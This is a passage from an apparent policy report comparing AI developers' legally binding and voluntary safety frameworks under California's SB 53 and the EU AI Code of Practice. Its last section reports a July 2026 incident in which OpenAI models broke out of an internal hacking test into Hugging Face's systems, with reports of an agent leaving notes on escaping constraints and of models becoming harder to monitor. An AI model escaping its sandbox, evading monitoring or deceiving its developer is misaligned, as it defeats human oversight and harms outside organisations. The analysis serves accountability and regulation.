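| Thresholds | Levels for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, in similar words | Separate High and Critical levels for AI that improves itself | Three tiers for loss of control, mostly provisional; harmful manipulation, with no tiers yet |
| Safeguards | Safeguards suited to the risk, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Particular safeguards for each threshold | A procedure for reporting safety incidents to the authorities |
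| Internal use | Some coverage of models used inside OpenAI | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity | A statement that the framework covers internal use "in some cases" |
| Amendments | OpenAI can change the text itself and lists the changes | – | A 30-day deadline for publishing material changes and the reasons for them |
| Grounds for stopping | No release until safeguards reduce the risk enough | Safeguards during development at the Critical level; an option to adjust safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them | A written record of what could make an accepted risk unacceptable |

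The voluntary text is less strict in some respects. Samadi (2026) explains in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* that the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The compliance framework uses figures close to those in SB 53, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, so it covers much smaller disasters. It also has tiers for a model's ability to act alone and evade monitoring, whereas the Preparedness Framework lists long-range autonomy only as a subject for research.

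The most important difference is in the row on cyberattacks, which caused the dispute in February. The compliance framework has tiers for cyberattacks, but OpenAI attaches no particular safeguards to them. It writes only that it "implements appropriate safety mitigations" and does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". Because the legal text does not specifically require a misalignment safeguard for these tiers, nobody could accuse OpenAI of omitting a required one if it released GPT-5.3-Codex today. The attorney general would have to argue that the safeguards OpenAI did have were not appropriate.

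OpenAI says in its compliance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, but it offers this as an example of past caution and does not promise to do it again. The framework's coverage of internal use may also be narrower than the law intends. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight, but OpenAI appears to cover only that risk.

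### Which text bound OpenAI before May

SB 53 required OpenAI to have a published framework from 1 January 2026, but it is unclear which document served as that framework for the first five months. OpenAI does not mention a predecessor in the compliance framework, and no earlier public statement seems to name one.

OpenAI most likely uses its Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53. Zhu collected the safety frameworks of twelve developers and their companion documents, and the collection contains no other OpenAI text from that period. OpenAI responded to the Midas Project's accusation by defending its reading of the Preparedness Framework and saying it was complying with SB 53. If the law did not cover that framework, saying so would have been a simpler defence.

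On this assumption, the disputed requirement was legally binding in February and stopped applying to new conduct in May, though the change would not excuse an earlier breach. OpenAI never had to list the requirement as deleted, because it had published a new document instead of revising the old one. A court might still treat the switch as a material change to OpenAI's framework, which SB 53 requires it to justify. In its announcement, OpenAI said the new text was meant to show how its practices align with the law, but did not identify any requirement it had left out.

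### Companies that kept one document

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI do not appear to have divided their frameworks. Zhu lists companion documents only for Anthropic and OpenAI, while the other four each revised a single text. Two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, a title close to the term in the law. Meta's framework had become the Superintelligence Scaling Framework by October 2026, according to the references in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026). Microsoft has used the title Frontier Governance Framework since February 2025, and OpenAI's legal text now has the same title.

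A company with a single document may lower its voluntary promises to the legal minimum. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the interval in SB 53, and said it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations". In December 2025, xAI still required a system to have a dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK before release. The following June, it replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable "systemic risk", a term from European regulation. With two documents, either company could have kept the stronger promise in the voluntary one.

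Zhu's comparison of successive versions can show whether this is typical. He followed 710 commitments through twelve revisions and recorded every change to what a company had to do, when, or for whom. The table gives his counts for one 2026 revision by each of these four companies and by Anthropic.

| Company | Documents | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
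| Anthropic (voluntary policy, February) | Two | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft (February) | One | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta (April) | One | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind (April) | One | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI (June) | One | 24 | 10 | 10 |

Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened, even though each had only one framework and the law now applied to it. Anthropic had a separate legal text and weakened its voluntary policy more than any of the other companies did. The counts give trivial and serious changes equal weight. Meta's count of 11, for example, includes replacing "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models at its high risk level. Still, the counts give little support to the idea that a company with a separate legal text will keep its voluntary commitments strong.

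Zhu also checked whether readers could learn of the changes from the companies' own accounts, such as changelogs or announcements. Of 392 changes in the eight revisions with an account, companies did not clearly identify 64%. For 30%, they did not even mention the type of commitment involved. Weakened commitments were harder to find than strengthened ones. Commitments that moved to another document or section were among the hardest to find, since companies did not clearly identify six of the eight moves. Claude models did much of the coding, and no human apart from Zhu checked it independently. Their results often differed on whether an announcement was clear enough, so the percentages are approximate.

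SB 53 requires a company to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list what it changed. Anthropic and OpenAI go further than the law requires by promising a changelog in their compliance frameworks. Zhu counted 44 changes in xAI's June revision and found no account of any kind. Unless xAI published a justification that he missed, this looks like a simpler case for the attorney general than OpenAI's disputed row.

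### What the standard left over

In Star's account, people eventually make new boundary objects from whatever does not fit a standard. Anthropic's use of separate documents partly follows this pattern. SB 53 has no obvious place for a company's recommendations to its competitors, or for a promise to delay that depends on what those competitors do, and Anthropic keeps both in its voluntary policy.

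OpenAI's documents fit Star's account less well, because that account suggests the official standard should be precise and the leftover text loose. OpenAI's compliance framework is full of words such as "appropriate" and "may", while the Preparedness Framework, which staff use to work out what a particular model needs, is more precise. SB 53 settled which text officials should enforce, but not what that text means. The loose and precise versions still exist, but they are now in separate documents.

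Another difference is that Star expected the new object to be made by the people whom a standard served badly, whereas here the company writes both documents. The Midas Project might want the misalignment safeguards back in the enforceable text, but only OpenAI can put them there. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the compliance framework, while its Safety Advisory Group interprets the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not state in the compliance framework which document prevails if they conflict.

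### Clarity and borrowed credibility

The best reason to separate the documents is that everyone can then see what is enforceable. A company's lawyers have less reason to remove an ambitious goal from a policy if there is no penalty for missing it. Commenting on Anthropic's rewrite, GovAI argued that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it will not follow. Safety staff can also try out a new threshold in a separate voluntary document before it becomes a legal duty, as Anthropic seems to have done twice in 2026.

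But separation also puts a company's most demanding promises beyond the regulator's reach. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise, and said companies would face penalties for breaking the commitments in their frameworks. In December it wrote that the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months later it openly withdrew its best-known commitment, the promise to pause. SB 53 did not prevent this, because Anthropic had used a different document to comply with the law.

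Each document can also make the other look stronger. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework, it pointed to its years of practice under the voluntary policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's post explaining the rewrite of that policy, cites the new laws as a success for voluntary policies like its own and names the compliance framework as a way the company meets them. OpenAI refers readers of its compliance framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it decides on releases. A customer could easily conclude that the law requires everything in both documents.

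The legal and voluntary texts differ less in practice than on paper, because California has limited means of finding out whether a company obeys either. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The voluntary scaling policy also has some enforcement inside the company, since Anthropic employees can report possible breaches or ask about them informally under a procedure expanded in early 2026.

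A company can reasonably keep goals and experiments with new thresholds out of its legally enforceable document. It is much harder to justify leaving out a safeguard that the company relies on when it tells the public that a model is safe to release. California could require companies to include every such safeguard in the enforceable document. Anthropic could then keep its roadmap voluntary, while OpenAI would have to move the safeguards it cites in its system cards into its compliance framework. Some companies would probably cite fewer safeguards, but readers would at least know which ones each company was willing to be held legally accountable for.

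### Lying about a voluntary policy

A false claim about a voluntary policy can still be illegal, because SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to statements about the legal framework. If OpenAI falsely announced that it had put misalignment safeguards in place for a model, the attorney general could enforce this ban, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* had proposed only a ban on lying about compliance with the framework, which would leave more room for false claims about a separate policy.

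If Anthropic broke its voluntary promise to delay a model, that alone would not make the promise a false statement. The attorney general would need evidence that Anthropic never meant to keep the promise, or that the company kept claiming to follow the policy after it had stopped.

He could also argue that the voluntary policy is itself a legal framework. SB 53 defines a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the Preparedness Framework arguably fits that definition, whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI could reply that the law requires one framework and that it has named one. The company has also written that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The law's text does not clearly settle the question.

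Consumer law offers another route. California prohibits business practices and advertising likely to deceive the public. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's supreme court allowed a lawsuit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though many of the statements appeared in press releases and letters instead of advertisements. The Federal Trade Commission has likewise pursued companies for breaking privacy promises that no law had required them to make. A specific claim about safeguards would be easier to challenge than a general claim to be responsible, which a court may dismiss as ordinary sales talk. Private individuals can sue under the California rules only if they have lost money or property, but the attorney general does not have to show such a loss. In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Bonta alleges, among other things, that the company made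 deceptive safety claims, so a California court may soon have to consider how far such rules apply to AI developers.

OpenAI may also have linked its two documents in a way the attorney general could use. OpenAI writes in the compliance framework that the two frameworks "together describe OpenAI's practices", which is a claim about what the company does now. If OpenAI stopped following the Preparedness Framework without correcting that sentence, the attorney general could argue that it had made a misleading statement in the document it wrote to comply with the law.

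## The European code: assigning information to each reader

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to put in the document it wrote for regulators. The European Union gives companies less choice. A European Commission form specifies whether each entry is for companies that build products on the model, for national authorities or for the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks).

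The form is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. According to The Decoder, 13 independent experts wrote the code, drawing on comments from more than 1,000 companies, academics, campaigners and others. The Act states its duties in general terms, and the code describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must find another way to show that it meets the duties.

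The code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale dangers that come with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 53.

### One form, three readers

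The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* shows which readers each entry is for. Companies that build on a model should receive their entries without asking. The AI Office has to request entries, state its legal basis and purpose, and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities have to make their requests through the AI Office. The table shows who receives some of the entries.

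| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Computation used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
| Training time | Number of days | A range, such as one to three months | – |
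| Methods for dealing with bias in the training data | Description | Description | – |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware and software needed | – | – | Description |

Suppose a company trains a language model with 73 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and a start-up uses the model to build software that ranks job applicants. The start-up learns from the form that the model has between 50 and 100 billion parameters. A national authority inspecting the software can get the same range, and the AI Office can get the figure of 73 billion, but an applicant rejected by the software gets no information from the form.

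The AI Office can use the more exact figure to check another entry. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below the threshold for systemic risk. If the company had reported only 2 × 10²⁴ operations, the AI Office would have a reason to ask how it arrived at that number. A national authority could not make this check, because it would have only the range for the model's size and a rounded 20 trillion tokens. Its estimate would run from 6 × 10²⁴ to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which includes values on both sides of the threshold. However, it doesn't need a better estimate to check whether recruitment software complies with the law.

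At Berkeley, Grinnell himself turned the shared labels into precise maps. On the European form, the company that built the model supplies both the loose and precise versions of each fact, and the form fixes how they relate. This leaves little room for misreading, since readers are unlikely to disagree about what "50 to 100 billion" means.

Some of the other assignments are harder to defend. The start-up has an obvious use for information on how the developer dealt with bias in the training data, because its software could treat some applicants unfairly, but the form reserves this entry for officials. The start-up gets a general account of how the developer processed the data, and the code lets it ask for more if it needs this to understand the model's capabilities and limitations.

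The form has no entry for test results or known limitations, which were central to the model card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed. The entry on intended uses is also loose, because a company can list either the uses it intends or those it prohibits, in about 200 words, or write "N/A" if neither suits its licence.

The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI Models Published* that signatories commit to providing the information but "may choose" to do so by completing the form. They must keep the documentation for each version of a model for ten years, according to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*.

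### The model report

Test results belong in the documents that companies write under the safety and security chapter. A company whose model poses systemic risk first needs a compliance framework that states when it will evaluate its models, how much risk it will accept and which safeguards it will use. The framework must cover four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This requirement is probably why OpenAI's legal text mentions manipulation, which SB 53 does not list among its catastrophic risks. The AI Office receives the framework without redactions.

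The company also writes a model report for each such model. It resembles a system card, but the company must add what could make the remaining risk unacceptable later and include random samples of what the model did in the tests. Officials can request more samples, so they should be able to judge a result like the blackmail test better than readers of Anthropic's system card could.

The AI Office normally receives the model report by the time the company puts the model on the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim version and finish the report within 15 business days. That limit is only slightly shorter than the 22 days Google took to publish its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, calling the model experimental would not have excused Google if the AI Office regarded the release as putting it on the market.

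The public gets much less. Companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. They can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Act also requires every provider to publish a summary of its training content, using a mandatory template from the AI Office. Europeans may therefore learn more about the largest American companies' models from the documents SB 53 requires than from those their own law requires.

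### Signatories and the AI Office's powers

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

Companies have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists what the AI Office can do now:

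- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require a company to correct a failing or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, have a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million, whereas California can seek at most $1 million per violation. A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The AI Office therefore decides first how to interpret a document, but the court makes the final decision.

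The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and uses its formal powers when these are not enough. It held such dialogues with companies during the first year, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. California had no office that OpenAI could ask about the disputed row in its Preparedness Framework. In Europe, a company can raise such a question in a dialogue before it releases a model, though its competitors and the public may never hear the answer.

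The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent letters requesting information from model providers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes the letters in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions. The AI Office has also set up channels for complaints, whistleblowers and reports from companies that build on models.

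Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It did not write to all of them, because it had been in close dialogue with some for months. It also asked more than 30 companies how they complied with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not answering.

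In October, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about tests in which their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. It had already decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

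*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

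The Commission has talked about going much further. In September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But by early December there was no public sign that it had compelled an evaluation, ordered a change to a model or imposed a fine under these rules. The AI Office has shown that it can make companies answer questions, but it is still unknown whether it can make them accept its reading of a document.

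### Uncertainty as a way to learn

In *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) apply the concept of the boundary object directly to the AI Act. They argue that lawmakers cannot remove all uncertainty about the Act's requirements in advance, and should not try to. In their view, some uncertainty is useful because it gives companies and officials a reason to work out together what a general requirement means for a particular system.

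The bathtub is a diagram by the sociologist James Coleman that connects a society's rules to the behaviour of individuals and back. On the way down, the Commission's rules push companies to adapt how they design and test their systems. On the way up, the companies' experience reaches the Commission, which can change the rules. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues add a middle level of organisations that translate the rules for companies and collect evidence from them. One of these organisations, the AI Office, enforces the rules, advises companies and helps to write codes of practice.

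The diagram shows who learns from whom. To explain how they learn, the paper uses Star and Griesemer's concept of boundary objects, which it applies to the AI system and the legal requirements. An engineer sees the system as something to build, while an official sees it as something to assess. Similarly, the engineer treats the requirements as a specification and the lawyer treats them as an obligation. The tools and documents that people use to settle what a requirement means are what Lee calls boundary negotiating artifacts.

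The paper's main setting is the regulatory sandbox, where a company develops a system under an authority's supervision and with its advice. For example, a small company making recruitment software might propose a fairness test. The authority responds, the company revises the test, and they gradually agree on what is sufficient. They then write a joint exit report, which can help others with similar questions.

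Deckenbrunnen and colleagues base their conclusions on the Act's text, earlier research and two technical designs from the literature. They did not observe a sandbox or interview participants. Some of the same researchers had proposed the first design, the Sandbox Configurator. Its users write the legal requirements and test goals in a machine-readable language, and each group sees the results on its own dashboard. The second design adapts the methods companies use to manage machine learning, and gives each group access to the same records at each stage of development. They conclude that such tools need a machine-readable core, separate access for each role, and results that can be reused in the next round.

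The paper comes closest to testing its argument when it describes workshops run by other people, in which companies and experts tried to turn draft rules into working procedures. Participants in a workshop on human oversight found the vague requirements a problem but also saw an advantage in being able to bring several perspectives to them. This is modest support for the argument, since the participants had no product at stake and faced no fine. According to the paper, nobody has yet established how well these concepts apply to regulation.

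The Model Documentation Form has one of the features that Deckenbrunnen and colleagues recommend, since each reader gets a suitable version of the same entry. But their paper mentions codes of practice only in passing, and its argument fits them less well than it fits sandboxes. In a sandbox, an official is present while the company decides what a requirement means, whereas under the code the company usually decides first and the AI Office reads about it afterwards. The uncertainty then benefits the company, whether or not anyone learns from it. The paper also warns that companies with more money and expertise than the regulator could steer the interpretation, and that standards fixed too early may soon be made obsolete by new technology.

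### Definitions, tests and stopping points

Separate entries prevent some misunderstandings, but companies still decide how to produce the information in them, including the numbers in the Model Documentation Form. Each company defines the unit in which it reports the amount of its training data, such as tokens or documents. It also describes its own method of measuring or estimating the computation it used, unless the Commission has prescribed one. Two companies could therefore fill in both entries honestly and precisely but give answers that can't be compared.

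Companies have more freedom in the safety documents. The code requires them to justify the level of risk they accept, but they choose that level and most of the tests, and they decide when they have tested enough. A company that spends a day trying to break its safeguards will probably report fewer weaknesses than one that spends a month. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, which Uuk summarises, the signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

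Maria Federica Martino Lena argues that verification would still miss something. In Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, she writes that many safety decisions look technical but are really judgements about values or business. She gives three examples:

- OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous requests, so when the model refused a task in a test of its abilities, the testers could not tell whether it would have succeeded. OpenAI counted refusals as successes.
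- OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relied mainly on the model's alignment and said it would not accept any further loss.
- Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later, its chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it.

The first choice can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 70% if refusals count as successes, 30% if they count as failures and 50% if the testers leave them out. OpenAI's choice to count them as successes is the cautious one, because it makes a dangerous ability harder to overlook. But an official comparing Astra's 70% with a competitor's 30% could misjudge which model was more dangerous.

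Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life at which companies have to make such judgements. It could follow the stages already in the code, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model. At each point, a company would state what it had decided and on what principles. The AI Office would compare companies' answers and question any company that regularly differed from the others, but it would not tell companies what to decide or set a standard for a good justification. Lena wants the taxonomy included in the next revision of the code.

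The proposal would have helped with GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability but not about its autonomy. If the list had included the question of what a company assumes when it cannot measure an ability, OpenAI would have had to give both answers together and explain why they differed.

A company could, however, answer with stock phrases, as many developers did when they wrote about limitations in model cards. The AI Office can demand a better answer, something Hugging Face never did, but officials may find it hard to reject a bad reason if there is no standard for a good one. OpenAI had also disclosed both of its choices about Astra in the system card, so the taxonomy would mainly make those two easier to find and compare with other companies' answers. That would still help the AI Office, which can hardly question a choice without recognising that the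 company made one.

The list would need regular updates too. Before 2025, few officials would have thought to ask what a company does when its model's reasoning becomes harder to monitor. An entry for decisions that fit nowhere else would help, provided the AI Office read those answers and used them to revise the list.

### What officials learn and the public does not

The best argument for confidential reporting is that the AI Office can only compare companies' choices well if the companies are frank with it. Anthropic, for example, was franker about its rate of progress in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one. Officials also need to know about any weakness in a company's safeguards that criminals could exploit, but publishing the details would increase the danger. Some of the campaigners and policy specialists whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed about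 model cards also wanted a safe way for companies to share documents on unfinished models.

Confidentiality does not guarantee that companies will be frank with the AI Office, because the office can fine them. But they also risk a fine if they give it incorrect or misleading information, so hiding a problem is dangerous too.

The drawback is that outsiders can no longer check the company or the regulator. The Midas Project could not have made its accusation in February if OpenAI had sent the Preparedness Framework and the system card only to officials. In Europe, companies have to publish training-data summaries, so Euractiv could report that many had provided very little information or none. The Commission later sent requests to companies that had not published a summary. Nobody outside the AI Office could notice a missing or thin model report this way.

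People also need to be able to judge the AI Office. It is a forum in Bovens's sense, but Deckenbrunnen and colleagues point out that it is not legally independent. It belongs to the Commission, which also promotes AI in Europe. If the Office settled the meaning of an unclear requirement in a private dialogue with one company, the European Parliament could not tell whether it had been too lenient, and other companies would not learn how to interpret the requirement.

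Confidential reporting is justified for details that could help an attacker and for a company's early doubts about its own model, but it is much harder to justify for the result of an official assessment. The AI Office could publish which requirement was in question, how it interpreted the wording and whether the company had to change anything, without releasing the model report. It could start with the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, whether or not the Commission opens a formal investigation.

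## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: what the documents left out

In July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that the models were its own. By then OpenAI had published two frameworks and a long series of system cards, but these documents mostly covered models it releases, and the intrusion happened during a test inside the company.

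### What OpenAI had written about internal testing

OpenAI had foreseen the danger. The table row in its Preparedness Framework behind the February dispute describes a model that gets around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. But the matching safeguards are for "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a hacking test counts as deployment. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High. OpenAI had not designated another model involved, a more capable research prototype, as Critical either.

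System cards were even less likely to help. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had never intended to release the prototype, so the prototype would never have needed a card. GPT-5.6 Sol was already a product, but a card is written to justify a release, so it concentrates on the safeguards that customers get. For the July test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It later wrote that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That may well be true, but the safeguards described in a system card were not in use during the test.

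OpenAI had admitted in the card for GPT-5.3-Codex that it monitored internal use after the fact. It did not give a fuller account until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. If OpenAI had published this in the spring, outsiders could have asked whether hacking tests were among the unmonitored runs.

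California's Office of Emergency Services may have known more, because large developers send it summaries of internal risks, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries mentioned the weaknesses that mattered in the July incident.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, defines four kinds of incident.

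| Kind of incident | What else the law requires | The July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or their alteration or theft | Death or bodily injury | No reported theft or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | A risk on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on this scale |
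| Loss of control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury |
| A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | No evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and signs of materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The legislature anticipated events like this one, and the law's list of catastrophic dangers includes both cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But developers have to report such events only if the harm is enormous or the loss of control kills or injures someone. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, late amendments added the condition of death or injury. That condition fits badly with the purpose of the reports, which AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes as letting governments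 intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. An escape that hurts nobody would give the state that kind of warning, but the developer doesn't have to report it.

Only the clause on deception can apply where there is no injury or damage. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking and did not mean the models to leave the test environment, so the exclusion does not clearly cover it, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. OpenAI's better argument is that a model can break through a barrier without deceiving whoever built it. The company would decide first whether the clause applied, and a court would consider the question only if the attorney general sued over a missing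 report.

Even a report to the Office of Emergency Services would not have informed the public, because the office keeps reports confidential and its annual summary, first due on 1 January 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated. The public learned whose models had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI chose to announce it.

### The letter from fifteen attorneys general

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and the attorneys general of fourteen other states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They said OpenAI might have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve eleven categories of records. These included everything about the intrusion and when OpenAI learned of it, earlier intrusions by its models, its rules for safe evaluations, and any complaints or recommendations about extra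 safeguards. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish whistleblowers.

The letter cites Reuters, the BBC, the website Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face's technical report and OpenAI's statement on the incident. It cites no system card and neither of OpenAI's frameworks. Willison similarly listed three documents that explained the event: a research paper on the hacking benchmark and the two companies' disclosures.

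The most damaging allegations in the letter concern what OpenAI knew beforehand. Reuters had reported that an AI agent left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, that earlier tests had revealed disconnected monitoring systems, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations. A company would be unlikely to include these details in a system card, and the attorneys general knew about them only because people familiar with OpenAI had talked to reporters.

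OpenAI and the attorneys general also disagree about who noticed the attack. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The attorneys general wrote that OpenAI was unaware its agent had escaped, and that it identified its own models as responsible only after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the FBI. Both accounts could be partly right if OpenAI's staff had seen something odd without tracing it to Hugging Face. Published policies can't resolve the disagreement, but logs and internal messages could show what OpenAI's staff knew and when.

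To judge a developer, a forum needs a record of what happened and a standard to compare it with. The attorneys general had standards in their own statutes but lacked the record, so they asked for records. Their letter is weaker evidence that the frameworks were useless, because they wrote it within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement and none of them can enforce SB 53. OpenAI's published promises may matter more later, because a claim that a company deceived consumers must be based on a public statement. The attorneys general could then compare OpenAI's internal rules for evaluations with what it had told the public.

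OpenAI's statement on the incident was the text all these readers shared. OpenAI said it was publishing early findings to help defenders understand what had happened, and the attorneys general used them as evidence. OpenAI wrote that its evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". The attorneys general borrowed this phrase to define the tests they demanded that OpenAI stop until it could show it could run them safely.

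The attorneys general's letter made a request that, taken literally, would have stopped the kind of test OpenAI uses to find out whether a model is High or Critical in cybersecurity. They could not compel OpenAI by letter, and it went on testing its next model's ability to develop attacks. Some of them then turned to subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general announced one on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that the investigation rests on consumer-protection law.

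*Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in November that Delaware, which had not signed the letter, had also served a subpoena. The state already had leverage over the company. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) announced that Delaware had secured "action on safety" when it agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring. Members of a US Senate subcommittee also sent Altman questions, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Even a subpoena may not produce the record quickly. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered mostly with public information.

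### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the July incident. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required the slowdown.

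The July attack looks a little like the second kind of Critical ability, so an outsider could reasonably ask whether the prototype had already reached that level. OpenAI said in its July and August statements that it had deactivated the prototype and restricted access, but it did not say how it had rated the prototype.

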